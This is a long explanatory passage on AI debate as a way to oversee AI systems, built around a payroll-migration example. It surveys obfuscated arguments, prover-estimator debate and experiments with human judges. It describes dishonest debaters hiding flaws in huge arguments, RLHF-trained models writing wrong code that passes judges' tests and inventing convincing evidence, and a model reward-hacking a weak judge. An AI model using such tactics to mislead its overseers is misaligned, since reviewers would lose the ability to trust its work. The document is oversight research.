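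Alice's estimates only have to be close enough to survive a challenge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show how she could exploit this leeway. In their example, Alice correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but she also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She wins with accurate evidence that she has chosen to hint at poor maintenance. In their mathematical model, the error in each slanted estimate is too small to lose her the debate, but the hints add up over many rounds. Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge her average error over several recent rounds. This catches a persistent slant but gives the judge more to check. For the payroll plan, the judge could reach a correct verdict and still have a false idea of who was to blame for a problem.

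### Bits and minutes

Thirty-three bits are about as much data as four letters of text, and 30 of them only give the location of the disputed step. If that step is a single gate, a person can check it in seconds. In the payroll plan, it might be a tax deduction, and the judge may need to read the employee's contract and several pages of tax rules to check it. In the theory, that check still counts as one question to the oracle.

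Doubly-efficient debate partly accounts for this, because the judge's time grows with the length of the question. If the question comes with 60 pages of rules and she reads a page in two minutes, she needs two hours to read them. That is a small part of her forty hours, and it would stay the same for a plan ten times as long. But if she would need a year of training in tax law to understand those pages, forty hours is too little to judge even a single step.

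Irving and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1,729. Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they narrow the dispute to one small inference. The inference might involve unfamiliar terms such as "free functors" and "left adjoints", but the judge may still be able to see that it follows from three statements both debaters accept, just as anyone can see that if all blips are blops and this is a blip, it is a blop. Because Alice has named the *first* mistake, she can't move to a different lemma when she starts losing.

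Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and asked whether people are good at checking logic when they don't understand the words. A debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical. In a long debate, a judge might also have to follow 100 statements while being able to keep only three in mind at a time. In theory this limit doesn't make her a less powerful judge, provided she can check each small part, but Irving and colleagues suspect that real people would make more mistakes.

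### What a plan of real actions lacks

The theorems about circuits and written instructions assume that both debaters and the judge already know a rule for reaching the answer. Nobody has such a rule for deciding whether a payroll plan is acceptable. Someone could write part of it: list every place that holds salary data and who can open each one, and reject the plan if anyone outside the payroll department has access. But if the rule leaves out temporary folders, Alice can follow it perfectly and win even though the salary file becomes public.

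Unlike a fixed checklist, a debate in natural language would let Bob raise the temporary folder even if no rule mentioned it, and the judge could agree that it matters. But the formula log₂ *m* + 3 wouldn't apply to such a debate, because there is no circuit with *m* gates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly cover plans in their 2023 work. Alice may propose a plan with a written argument for why it will work. The instructions then require checking every part of that argument, but the human judge examines only a few parts. The theorem's guarantee covers only arguments that people could check in full if they had enough time, so it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, which was about plans whose effects people couldn't work out from what they know.

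The debaters also need evidence of the plan's effects that they can show the judge. Irving and colleagues require that neither debater can falsify this evidence, and point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. If the agent can edit the log of its own actions, Bob may know that a folder is public but be unable to prove it. In the theory of doubly-efficient debate, search results and sensor readings count as answers from the oracle, so a trial run could settle many arguments about the payroll plan. Where no trial run is possible, as in a negotiation with suppliers, Alice and Bob can only argue about forecasts.

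The judge also has to assess the final disputed step correctly. If she does this 90% of the time and Bob always finds the flaw, she catches 90% of flawed plans, compared with 59% in the tree of reviewers, where five people had to pass on the report of a flaw. This comparison assumes that Alice doesn't put the flaw in a kind of step the judge always gets wrong. Allowing for noisy answers doesn't solve this problem. If most people share a misconception about temporary folders, Alice can correctly predict their mistake and survive every challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they don't know how far debate can cope with an oracle that gives wrong answers to some questions.

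Finally, Bob has to be able to find the error. If he is much weaker than Alice, she may tell lies that he can't refute, so Irving and colleagues would use two copies of the same model. The copies have equal ability, but they also miss the same flaws. If both miss 8% of flaws, Bob finds at most 92%, and a judge who is right 90% of the time catches at most 83%.

Limited computing power causes a further problem when Alice's case rests on many layers of subclaims. With ten subclaims per claim and ten levels, there are ten billion claims at the bottom. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that doubly-efficient debate can settle such a case with one question to a person, but the debaters may have to work through the whole tree of claims, which usually isn't feasible. It also says that finding the false subclaim may take far more computation than producing all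 of them. Alice could therefore write a false argument that is too large for Bob to search, even if he is as capable as she is. This is called an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) is one attempt to deal with the problem, for arguments whose conclusions survive small errors in their supporting claims.

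## Long arguments whose flaw is hard to find

Irving and others had foreseen the problem in theory, and it later appeared in debates between people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. The judges had passed a test of attention and critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they needed the debaters' help. At first, a debater with the wrong answer could evade questions, change what a word meant, or stall by repeating questions. The researchers changed the rules to stop each trick, for example by adding cross-examination. But the dishonest debater could still give a long argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't find.

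One such argument reached the wrong answer "It speeds up" through "yes" answers to two subquestions, each of which rested on further subquestions. Nobody could tell at the early branches which half contained the mistake, and the researchers saw no easy way to find it without checking every subquestion. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. Their published examples show that the tactic exists, but they reported no success rates and hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so nobody knows how often it would win.

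### One false claim in a thousand

To build an argument whose flaw is hard to find, a dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest debater would say. She then defends it with another subclaim chosen the same way, and so on. After enough rounds, she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any answer.

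Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, which is easier to follow with the payroll migration. Alice wants to defend the false claim that nobody outside the payroll department can read the salary file. She picks a fact that neither debater can easily find out, such as whether a certain clean-up job ran last Tuesday, and makes two claims:

1. The clean-up job ran.
2. If the clean-up job ran, nobody outside the department can read the file.

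Alice's conclusion follows from the two claims together. The conclusion is false, so exactly one of the claims is false. If the job ran, the second claim is false. If the job didn't run, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in logic an "if" claim counts as true when its condition is false. Bob knows that Alice is wrong, but he can only guess which claim to dispute.

Alice can split each claim again, using a new unknown fact each time. The number of claims doubles with every round, and exactly one of them is always false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each 99.9% likely to be true, but the conclusion is still false. If she splits only the claim that Bob challenges, she writes just 20 claims over ten rounds, and Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing right every time.

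A judge who wanted to read all 1,024 claims would need about 17 hours, at a minute each. Seven more rounds would produce 131,072 claims, which would take her 2,185 hours to read. If the judge has twice as much time, Alice can use it up with one more round, so giving the judge more time doesn't solve the problem as long as neither debater can find the error.

The judge also can't reject every argument of this kind, because a true conclusion may rest on 1,024 claims that all have to hold. A dishonest Bob can then say that one of them is false but he doesn't know which, just as an honest Bob would. The judge learns little by checking some of the claims, because almost all of them are correct even if Alice is lying. If she starts out thinking it equally likely that Alice is honest or lying, and checks 100 of the 1,024 claims without finding a fault, the probability that the argument is false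 drops only from 50% to 47%.

One honest argument in the physics debates already had around 30 subquestions when less than half of it had been written out. Where the debaters' estimates differed most, one gave about 100% and the other 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

### Knowing that a claim is false without knowing why

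Bob can be sure that Alice's conclusion is false and still be unable to find the mistake in her argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, and much of today's encryption relies on such factors being hard to find. If Alice claims that the number is prime, she can say that it has no factor below some number X and none above it, choosing X so that a factor is equally likely on either side. If Bob could reliably tell which half of her claim was false each time she split it further, he would find a factor. The halving procedure that exposed Alice's false count of the primes below 1,000 therefore fails here, although both debaters know that she is lying.

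Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge. Bob can point out that anyone can check the proof behind his test, whereas nobody can search all the numbers below X. In the physics debates, they found no such visible difference between honest and dishonest arguments. One reader proposed a second debate about whether Alice's argument was of the suspicious kind. Someone replied that this was the obvious next step, but that the best evidence might be a feeling. A person who has solved many physics problems can sense that one approach will get messy and another won't, but can't prove it to a beginner.

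Experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something even when they can't write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step, because they rely on concepts and experience that would take a very long time to spell out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the same difficulty for AI systems. A computation may be short in the form an AI can judge but too long to produce in the form a person can judge. A debater who could write out and check the whole long form would find the flaw in an opponent's argument.

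Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could settle any question that has an argument people could follow step by step, however long. They came to think this was too optimistic. When debaters have limited computing power, they wrote, a judge can trust an argument only if a random search of it would find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is small or because its conclusion holds unless it contains many errors. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. A tree of reviewers has the same weakness, because a reviewer may divide a question into parts that the reviewers below can't answer.

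### Asking Bob for probabilities

In June 2025, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposed a different role for Bob. Its main example is a pull request, a batch of changes a programmer asks to add to a shared program. In an ordinary debate, Bob might claim that one function returns the wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step, Bob disputes one call to a software library, and Alice quotes the library's documentation. Bob replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

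This works if Bob has found the bug, which is hard in a large pull request. But reviewers can often estimate where bugs are likely and ask for tests of those parts. *Prover-estimator debate* requires only this of Bob. Alice, the prover, has to supply enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if Bob isn't sure about any single test. If the code has a bug that neither of them can find, Bob gives low probabilities and Alice can't reliably show that any of them is unreasonable.

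The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice states whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice divides the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each.
3. Alice picks a subclaim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and states whether it is too high or too low. They then divide that subclaim in the same way.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim.

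Alice gets a small reward if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. In each later round, she gains if Bob's probabilities for the subclaims don't fit the probability he gave the claim above them and she correctly named the direction of his error. In the last round, his probability is compared with the human verdict instead. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The rewards increase each round, so exposing an error late makes up for anything she lost earlier.

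In the argument with 1,000 claims, one of which is false, Bob gives the conclusion a probability near zero and each claim a probability of 99.9%. These probabilities are consistent because he believes that exactly one claim is false but doesn't know which. Alice doesn't know either, so the claim she picks is almost certainly true, and Bob's probability for it is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. She gains almost nothing from picking it, and she got almost nothing at the start because Bob disagreed with her answer.

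A dishonest Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. Suppose all 1,000 claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can call the conclusion false, give each claim a 99.9% probability, and again be off by only a tenth of a percentage point on each. Alice can't get him penalized for being completely wrong about the conclusion. To win, she needs an argument with *stability*, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the claim they support.

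The July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the original main theorem, measures this with a number *ρ* (rho). An argument is *ρ*-stable if errors of at most *ε* in the probabilities of its subclaims can change the probability of its conclusion by at most *ρε*. The argument that needs all 1,000 claims has a *ρ* of 1,000, since an error of 0.1% in each claim's probability can move the conclusion from certainly true to certainly false.

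The protocol comes with two guarantees, where *d* is the number of levels of division:

- *Completeness*: if Alice answers correctly and divides each claim in a ρ-stable way, her average reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
- *Soundness*: for every strategy that Alice might use, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob's strategy needs somewhat more computation than hers.

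An Alice who is right on every question therefore earns more than one who is right on 70% of them, but the difference can be very small. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, the honest Alice earns an average of 1/4,096, where the largest reward in the last round is 1. It may therefore take thousands of debates to see which strategy earns more.

Only completeness requires stability. Bob can keep Alice from gaining by a false argument even if it is unstable, but she may not be able to win with a true one that is unstable. The payroll reviewer is therefore less likely to accept a bad plan but more likely to reject a good one. Barnes and Christiano asked how to tell a long true argument from a long false one, and prover-estimator debate doesn't do that when the arguments are unstable.

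Soundness also holds only on average over many questions, so it gives Alice a reason to learn honesty during training but doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on each plan. The proof builds Bob's probabilities by gradient descent, which improves them in small steps, but each step needs the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not a practical way to build him. The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each division, so Alice has to keep that number small.

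### Letting Bob reject fragile arguments

Li and colleagues proposed a simpler protocol in 2026. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob can then object that the division is too sensitive to errors, and if he is right, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and Alice divides that one next. At the last level, a person judges a single subclaim, and Alice loses if her answer to it was wrong.

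In one example, an AI agent has written a research paper, and one of its claims is justified if most of the published studies support it. Suppose there are 99 studies, so a majority is 50, and Alice says 66 support the claim. If the claim is unjustified, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance (slightly more than 1/4) of picking one she is wrong about. After 16 independent picks, his chance of having found at least one is about 99%.

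If Alice says that only 50 studies support the claim, a single false answer is enough to overturn the result. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, which the protocol lets him refuse to do.

| Studies that Alice says support the claim | Fewest false answers if the claim is unjustified | Chance that a random pick finds one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
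| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The number in the last column is the *fractional block sensitivity* of Alice's argument. In this example, it is simply 1 divided by the chance in the column before it. For other rules, Bob gives each subclaim *i* a weight *tᵢ* of zero or more. He makes sure that the weights add up to at least 1 over every set of errors that would overturn the result, and keeps the total weight as small as possible. That smallest total is ρ:

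ρ = min Σ tᵢ

He then picks each subclaim with probability *tᵢ*/ρ. If Alice's claim is false, her wrong answers have a total weight of at least 1, so his chance of picking one of them is at least 1/ρ. If a claim needs all of its *q* subclaims to be true, any one error overturns it, so each subclaim needs a weight of 1 and ρ is *q*.

This is the same number as in the definition of stability, so both protocols handle the same arguments. But the new protocol gives a guarantee for each question rather than an average over many, and Bob's strategy works whatever Alice does. Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, without estimating whether any of them is true.

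### What the search costs, and who pays

A study that Bob picks may itself be hard to judge, so Alice has to divide the claim that it is sound and relevant, and so on through *d* levels. If her first claim is false, each pick leads to another false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ, so the whole path ends at one with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 subclaims per division, ρ = 4 and five levels, the two ways of searching compare as follows:

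- checking every claim at the bottom: qᵈ = 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion claims
- following random paths: about ρᵈ = 4⁵ = 1,024 paths for each false claim that turns up

Bob's search succeeds because stability forces Alice to give many false answers, whereas the earlier finding that a random sample is almost useless applies to a single fatal step. If she says at every level that 66 of 99 subclaims hold, at least 17 of her answers under each false claim must be false, which makes at least 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, false claims at the bottom.

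If a person judged the end of every path at one minute each, she could judge 2,400 in forty hours and would catch a false claim with a probability of at least 90%. Reaching 99% would take about 79 hours. But she would have to be extremely accurate, because one false alarm per thousand checks would usually make an honest Alice lose, just as it would get most flawless plans in the random sample rejected. This problem doesn't arise in the theorem because the human verdict is correct by definition.

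Bob can do the searching for the judge. He follows the paths, predicts what people would say about the claim at the end of each one, and brings her only a claim he expects her to reject. She then answers one question and the debaters do the rest of the work, which is how Li and colleagues describe their result. Alice has to answer 495 subclaims per path (five levels of 99), and Bob has to follow thousands of paths. This also deals with most of the judge's false alarms, but it works only if Bob predicts people's verdicts well.

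Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better. Their lower bound treats Bob and the judge as one checker, who is honest, sees the whole tree of claims, and may choose each question in light of the earlier answers. If every division has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the checker gives the right verdict with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*, the number *m* of human judgements that the checker needs is at least

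m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ.

For an error rate of 1% and ρᵈ = 1,024, that is 1,004 judgements. This is because, however the checker chooses *m* questions, Alice can place her errors so that they overturn the conclusion and the checker has at most an *m*/ρᵈ chance of asking about any of them.

The lower bound on the number of judgements is high when every step of a plan has to be right. With 100,000 necessary steps and one level, ρ is 100,000, and a checker who is right 99% of the time needs at least 98,000 judgements. Repeatedly splitting the plan in half doesn't reduce this number, because the sensitivity doubles at every level.

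Bob could do that many checks in a single pass through the plan, but checking combinations is harder. The claim that no three steps together leak the salary file is true only if it holds for every set of three steps, and there are about 167 trillion sets. At a million sets per second, Bob would need more than five years to check them all. Listing the steps by folder would shorten the search, as it did for pairs.

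All of this treats human judgement as a *black box*, like the oracle in doubly-efficient debate. Mathematicians have found much stronger protocols for computations whose internal workings they can inspect, as Li and colleagues note. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could inspect human judgement in the same way, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption about it would help and whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

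### Plans that can survive a wrong step

Li and colleagues consider the restriction to stable arguments natural, because people should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. When scientists combine the results of many studies, they apply a similar test by leaving out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

Part of the payroll plan passes this test easily. Suppose the migration is acceptable if at most 1,000 of the 100,000 records are wrong, because the company can correct that many before payday. Alice marks every record as correct. If the migration is unacceptable, at least 1,001 of her marks are false, so ρ is about 100, and the reviewer has a 99% chance of finding a false mark by checking 458 records at random. At a minute per record, she can do this herself in less than eight hours.

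Checkpoints help when the order of the steps matters. The agent could divide the migration into ten stages and run three different tests after each one. If fewer than two tests pass, it restores the copy it saved before the stage began. The reviewer then has to believe that each of the ten stages ended well, rather than that all 100,000 steps are right, and two passed tests out of three support each of those ten claims. If all 30 tests appear to have passed, the conclusion can be false only if at least two test results in the same stage are wrong. If Bob picks a stage at random and then one of its tests, his chance of finding a wrong result is at least 1/10 × 2/3 = 1/15. The sensitivity has fallen from 100,000 to 15, and the argument is now small enough for the reviewer to check all 30 results.

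Redundancy of this kind requires tests that don't share a weakness. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that enough independent evidence for each human judgement can make an argument stable, but the protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent. If none of the three tests covers temporary folders, all three can pass while the salary file is open to everyone. Each result is then true, so Bob has no false subclaim to find. The mistake is in the rule that two passed tests are enough. A judge who relies on redundancy therefore needs some other reason to believe that the tests don't share a weakness, or she may accept a bad plan.

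Secrecy is much harder to make stable than accurate copying. A single step that puts the file in a public folder is enough to leak it, however carefully the agent handles the other 99,999 steps, and restoring a backup doesn't make the data secret again. Instead of trying to judge the plan, the company could change it so that the storage system blocks anyone outside the payroll department from seeing salary data. The reviewer could then examine that rule and a few independent tests of it, and most of the steps would no longer matter for secrecy. She would still have to check that no step could switch the rule off or copy the data to another system.

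Many plans don't allow even that much redesign. An agent can't delete the only copy of a database in three independent attempts and go with the majority result. A company in a year-long negotiation with suppliers can't return to an earlier state if an offer it made in March turns out to have been a mistake. Such a plan may be excellent, but if its success depends on every step, the best argument for it will be unstable, and Li and colleagues' protocol would let Bob reject it without finding a flaw.

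## Experiments on judges with limited time or limited access

The theory of debate mostly assumes that the person who settles the last disputed claim gets it right. Several research groups have measured how often people do. Most of their experiments with human judges use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mainly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The researchers either give the judge too little time to read the story or don't show it to her, and she chooses between two answers, so she would be right half the time by guessing. The researchers know which answer is correct because people who read the story without a time limit agreed on it.

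### Ninety seconds with a story

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether reading arguments for opposing answers helps people answer questions about a story they have little time to read. Fourteen experienced writers each argued for the answer they were given, right or wrong, in up to 500 characters, and added one to three quotations from the story. The judges were 194 crowd workers who had 90 seconds with the story, enough to read 375 words, or 7.5% of it, at 250 words a minute.

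The judges answered some questions with only the story, some with the quotations as well, and the rest with both the quotations and the arguments. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The quotations helped, but the arguments had no clear effect.

Lack of time does not seem to explain this result, even though two arguments with their quotations could take about 90 seconds to read. In a pilot, accuracy hardly changed between limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. In the main experiment, judges who had arguments typically answered after 57 seconds, and those who took longer on average were no more accurate. Nearly a quarter of the judges who completed a survey said they had distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

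The arguments might also have failed because neither writer answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a reply to each argument and gave judges up to five minutes per judgement. They used 16 judges, the better half of 32 who took part in a pilot. A judge could abstain, and the researchers tried two payment schemes. Under one, it paid to abstain unless she was at least 60% sure, and under the other, at least 75%. After the second round, the results were:

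| Worth answering if | What judges had besides the story | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% sure | Quotations, arguments and replies | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% sure | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% sure | Quotations, arguments and replies | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Arguments didn't help under either scheme. The stricter scheme reduced wrong answers, but mostly because judges answered fewer questions. Of the questions they answered, they got between 78% and 83% right in all four rows, and the differences were too small to rule out chance. A payroll reviewer who is allowed to say "I don't know" will approve fewer bad plans, but someone else then has to decide on the plans she leaves open.

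### Judges who never see the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, withheld the story from the judge. Two debaters who had read it argued for opposite answers, and each could quote up to 250 characters of it per round. The software marked genuine quotations, so neither debater could invent one. The judge saw an average of 3.5% of the story over a debate. The 19 participants took turns debating and judging. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team and six belonged to the research team.

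The judge had no clock, but every extra round cost her points. Her score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability she gave to the correct answer at the end and *t* is the number of times she asked for another round. If she is 80% sure of the right answer, another round pays only if it raises that to about 83%. This makes her economise on attention, as a reviewer with a fixed budget must, although it doesn't show what she could do in a given number of minutes.

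The comparison condition was *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. Michael and colleagues started collecting debates in February 2023 and added consultancy only in June, so the two groups differ in more than the procedure.

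A consultant who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of all the consultancies the judge got wrong, she failed to get the decisive passage out of a dishonest consultant. In a third of the debates she got wrong, she stopped too early, either after one round or as soon as she changed her mind, so neither debater could respond to her final reason. A reviewer who questions an agent about its summary of its own payroll migration is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy, and she has to think of the question that would expose the leak.

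With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate did no better than consultancy (78% and 80%). GPT-4 quoted less and often repeated itself, and it was poor at defending wrong answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second program picked the most persuasive one. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words, which takes less than four minutes to read. They recruited 30 people and kept 21 as judges, who gave 953 verdicts in the final test without a time limit. Language models judged the same questions:

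| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human judges came close to the 89% accuracy that people reach on such questions with the whole story and no time limit, though the questions in this experiment were probably somewhat easier. Letting a judge question the debaters made no difference.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were, using model judges. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. The results with human experts fit this pattern, as accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy when Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with skilled people. If the pattern continues to hold, a reviewer who relies on an agent's own account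 will do worse as agents improve, but one who hears an opponent may do better. Both experiments tested this only on stories and only with debaters who could prove their quotations.

### What the quotations did

These experiments differ from those of Parrish and colleagues in the number of rounds, the time allowed and what the judge could see. The number of rounds probably doesn't explain the different results. Khan and colleagues tested one to six rounds and found that extra rounds didn't help strong model judges and made weaker ones less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports equal accuracy for one and two rounds, also with a model judge. Time alone doesn't explain much either, since arguments still didn't help judges who had five minutes and a reply to read.

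The choice of comparison probably matters more. In both of Parrish and colleagues' experiments, judges who saw no arguments still had the story, and all except those in the story-only condition also had quotations chosen by both sides. Khan and colleagues' unaided judges had only the question, so the 28 percentage points that debate added include the benefit of seeing any evidence at all.

To separate the effect of evidence from that of argument, Khan and colleagues showed a model judge the same quotations with and without the debaters' own words. The judge was considerably more accurate with the quotations alone. The debaters' words helped whoever was defending the wrong answer. The judge was least accurate when it saw arguments without quotations.

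*Double consultancy* is another way to isolate the effect of debate. The judge reads one consultant's argument for each answer, but the consultants don't reply to each other. On questions that *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* classes as easy, the judge was right 82.5% of the time with debate, 82.2% with double consultancy and 73.5% with a single consultant. On hard questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. In both cases, most of the improvement over a single consultant came from hearing both sides.

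For the payroll plan, this suggests that a helper is most useful when it shows the reviewer steps 12,000 and 71,000, and that its arguments about them may add little. But a reader can usually understand a plain-language quotation from a story, whereas the reviewer may not understand a line from a database log until someone explains it, and that explanation is itself an argument.

### Three minutes with a persuasive answer

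Developers often train models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters miss certain errors, training may favour outputs that contain them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after such training. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a QuALITY question, with the story available. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on tests of their own. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions. The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted many more of the wrong outputs:

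| Task | Time allowed | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings from the same task | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, ratings of general chat | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row's setting, people's overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. They weren't trying less hard, since they used all three minutes for the story questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

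In a pilot for the programming task, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. The trained model learned to write wrong programs that passed all three to five tests a judge wrote. One of these programs passed only 27% of the full set of tests, whereas the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% but failed the judge's first test. The trained model's code was also harder to follow, so judges relied more on their tests. On the story questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

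In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems with the training. For the story questions, the program cut off each story so early that in about 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The model that predicted ratings was never given the story, so it could reward only how plausible an answer sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. With the shortened stories, the newer model learned little, but it didn't learn to hack the reward.

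Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluation often works that way. Chandna and colleagues found this unconvincing, partly because the original paper doesn't mention it. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback, but they question how often ordinary training on paid raters' judgements has this effect. They corrected only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with people.

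The original figures are therefore weak evidence that RLHF normally makes models misleading, but they are better evidence about the judges. People with three or ten minutes accepted far more of the persuasive models' wrong outputs, whatever had made those models persuasive, and spending a little longer on the programs didn't prevent this. Nobody gave the same judges an hour, so it is unknown how many of these mistakes they would have avoided with more time.

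### Judges who can see the whole problem

A payroll reviewer is allowed to look at any step. In that respect she is closer to the judges in two experiments from 2026, which could see the full problem and the proposed answer. Both experiments used language models as judges, so the results show how a weak model supervises a stronger one and may not apply to people.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic either agreed or disagreed with it. Unlike the debaters in the story experiments, neither model had to defend an answer it considered wrong. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who accepts every solution scores badly.

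Debate improved on consultancy in three of the five debater-judge pairs, by 14 to 16 points with the main instructions. It made no measurable difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Almost all the gain came from a single independent critique, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

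In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken, relying on the critic's word and summarising the objection. These two conditions fit the results, but five pairs are too few to test them well.

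In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model against such a judge for a long time. They used the judge's verdicts as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. In ordinary training, the stronger model learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the stronger model was also trained to critique its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

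The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues consider the judge's lasting reliability more important than the gain of about two percentage points, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

The researchers got this result only by limiting each critique to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. They think debate training probably leads to this by default. However, 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake. An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the first model reply to the critic compensated for that.

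People have a milder form of the same bias. In the experiment with 90 seconds per story, every ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported. A reviewer who rejects the payroll plan because of a critic's 2,000-word objection may be reacting to the objection's length.

### Trusting the helper too much

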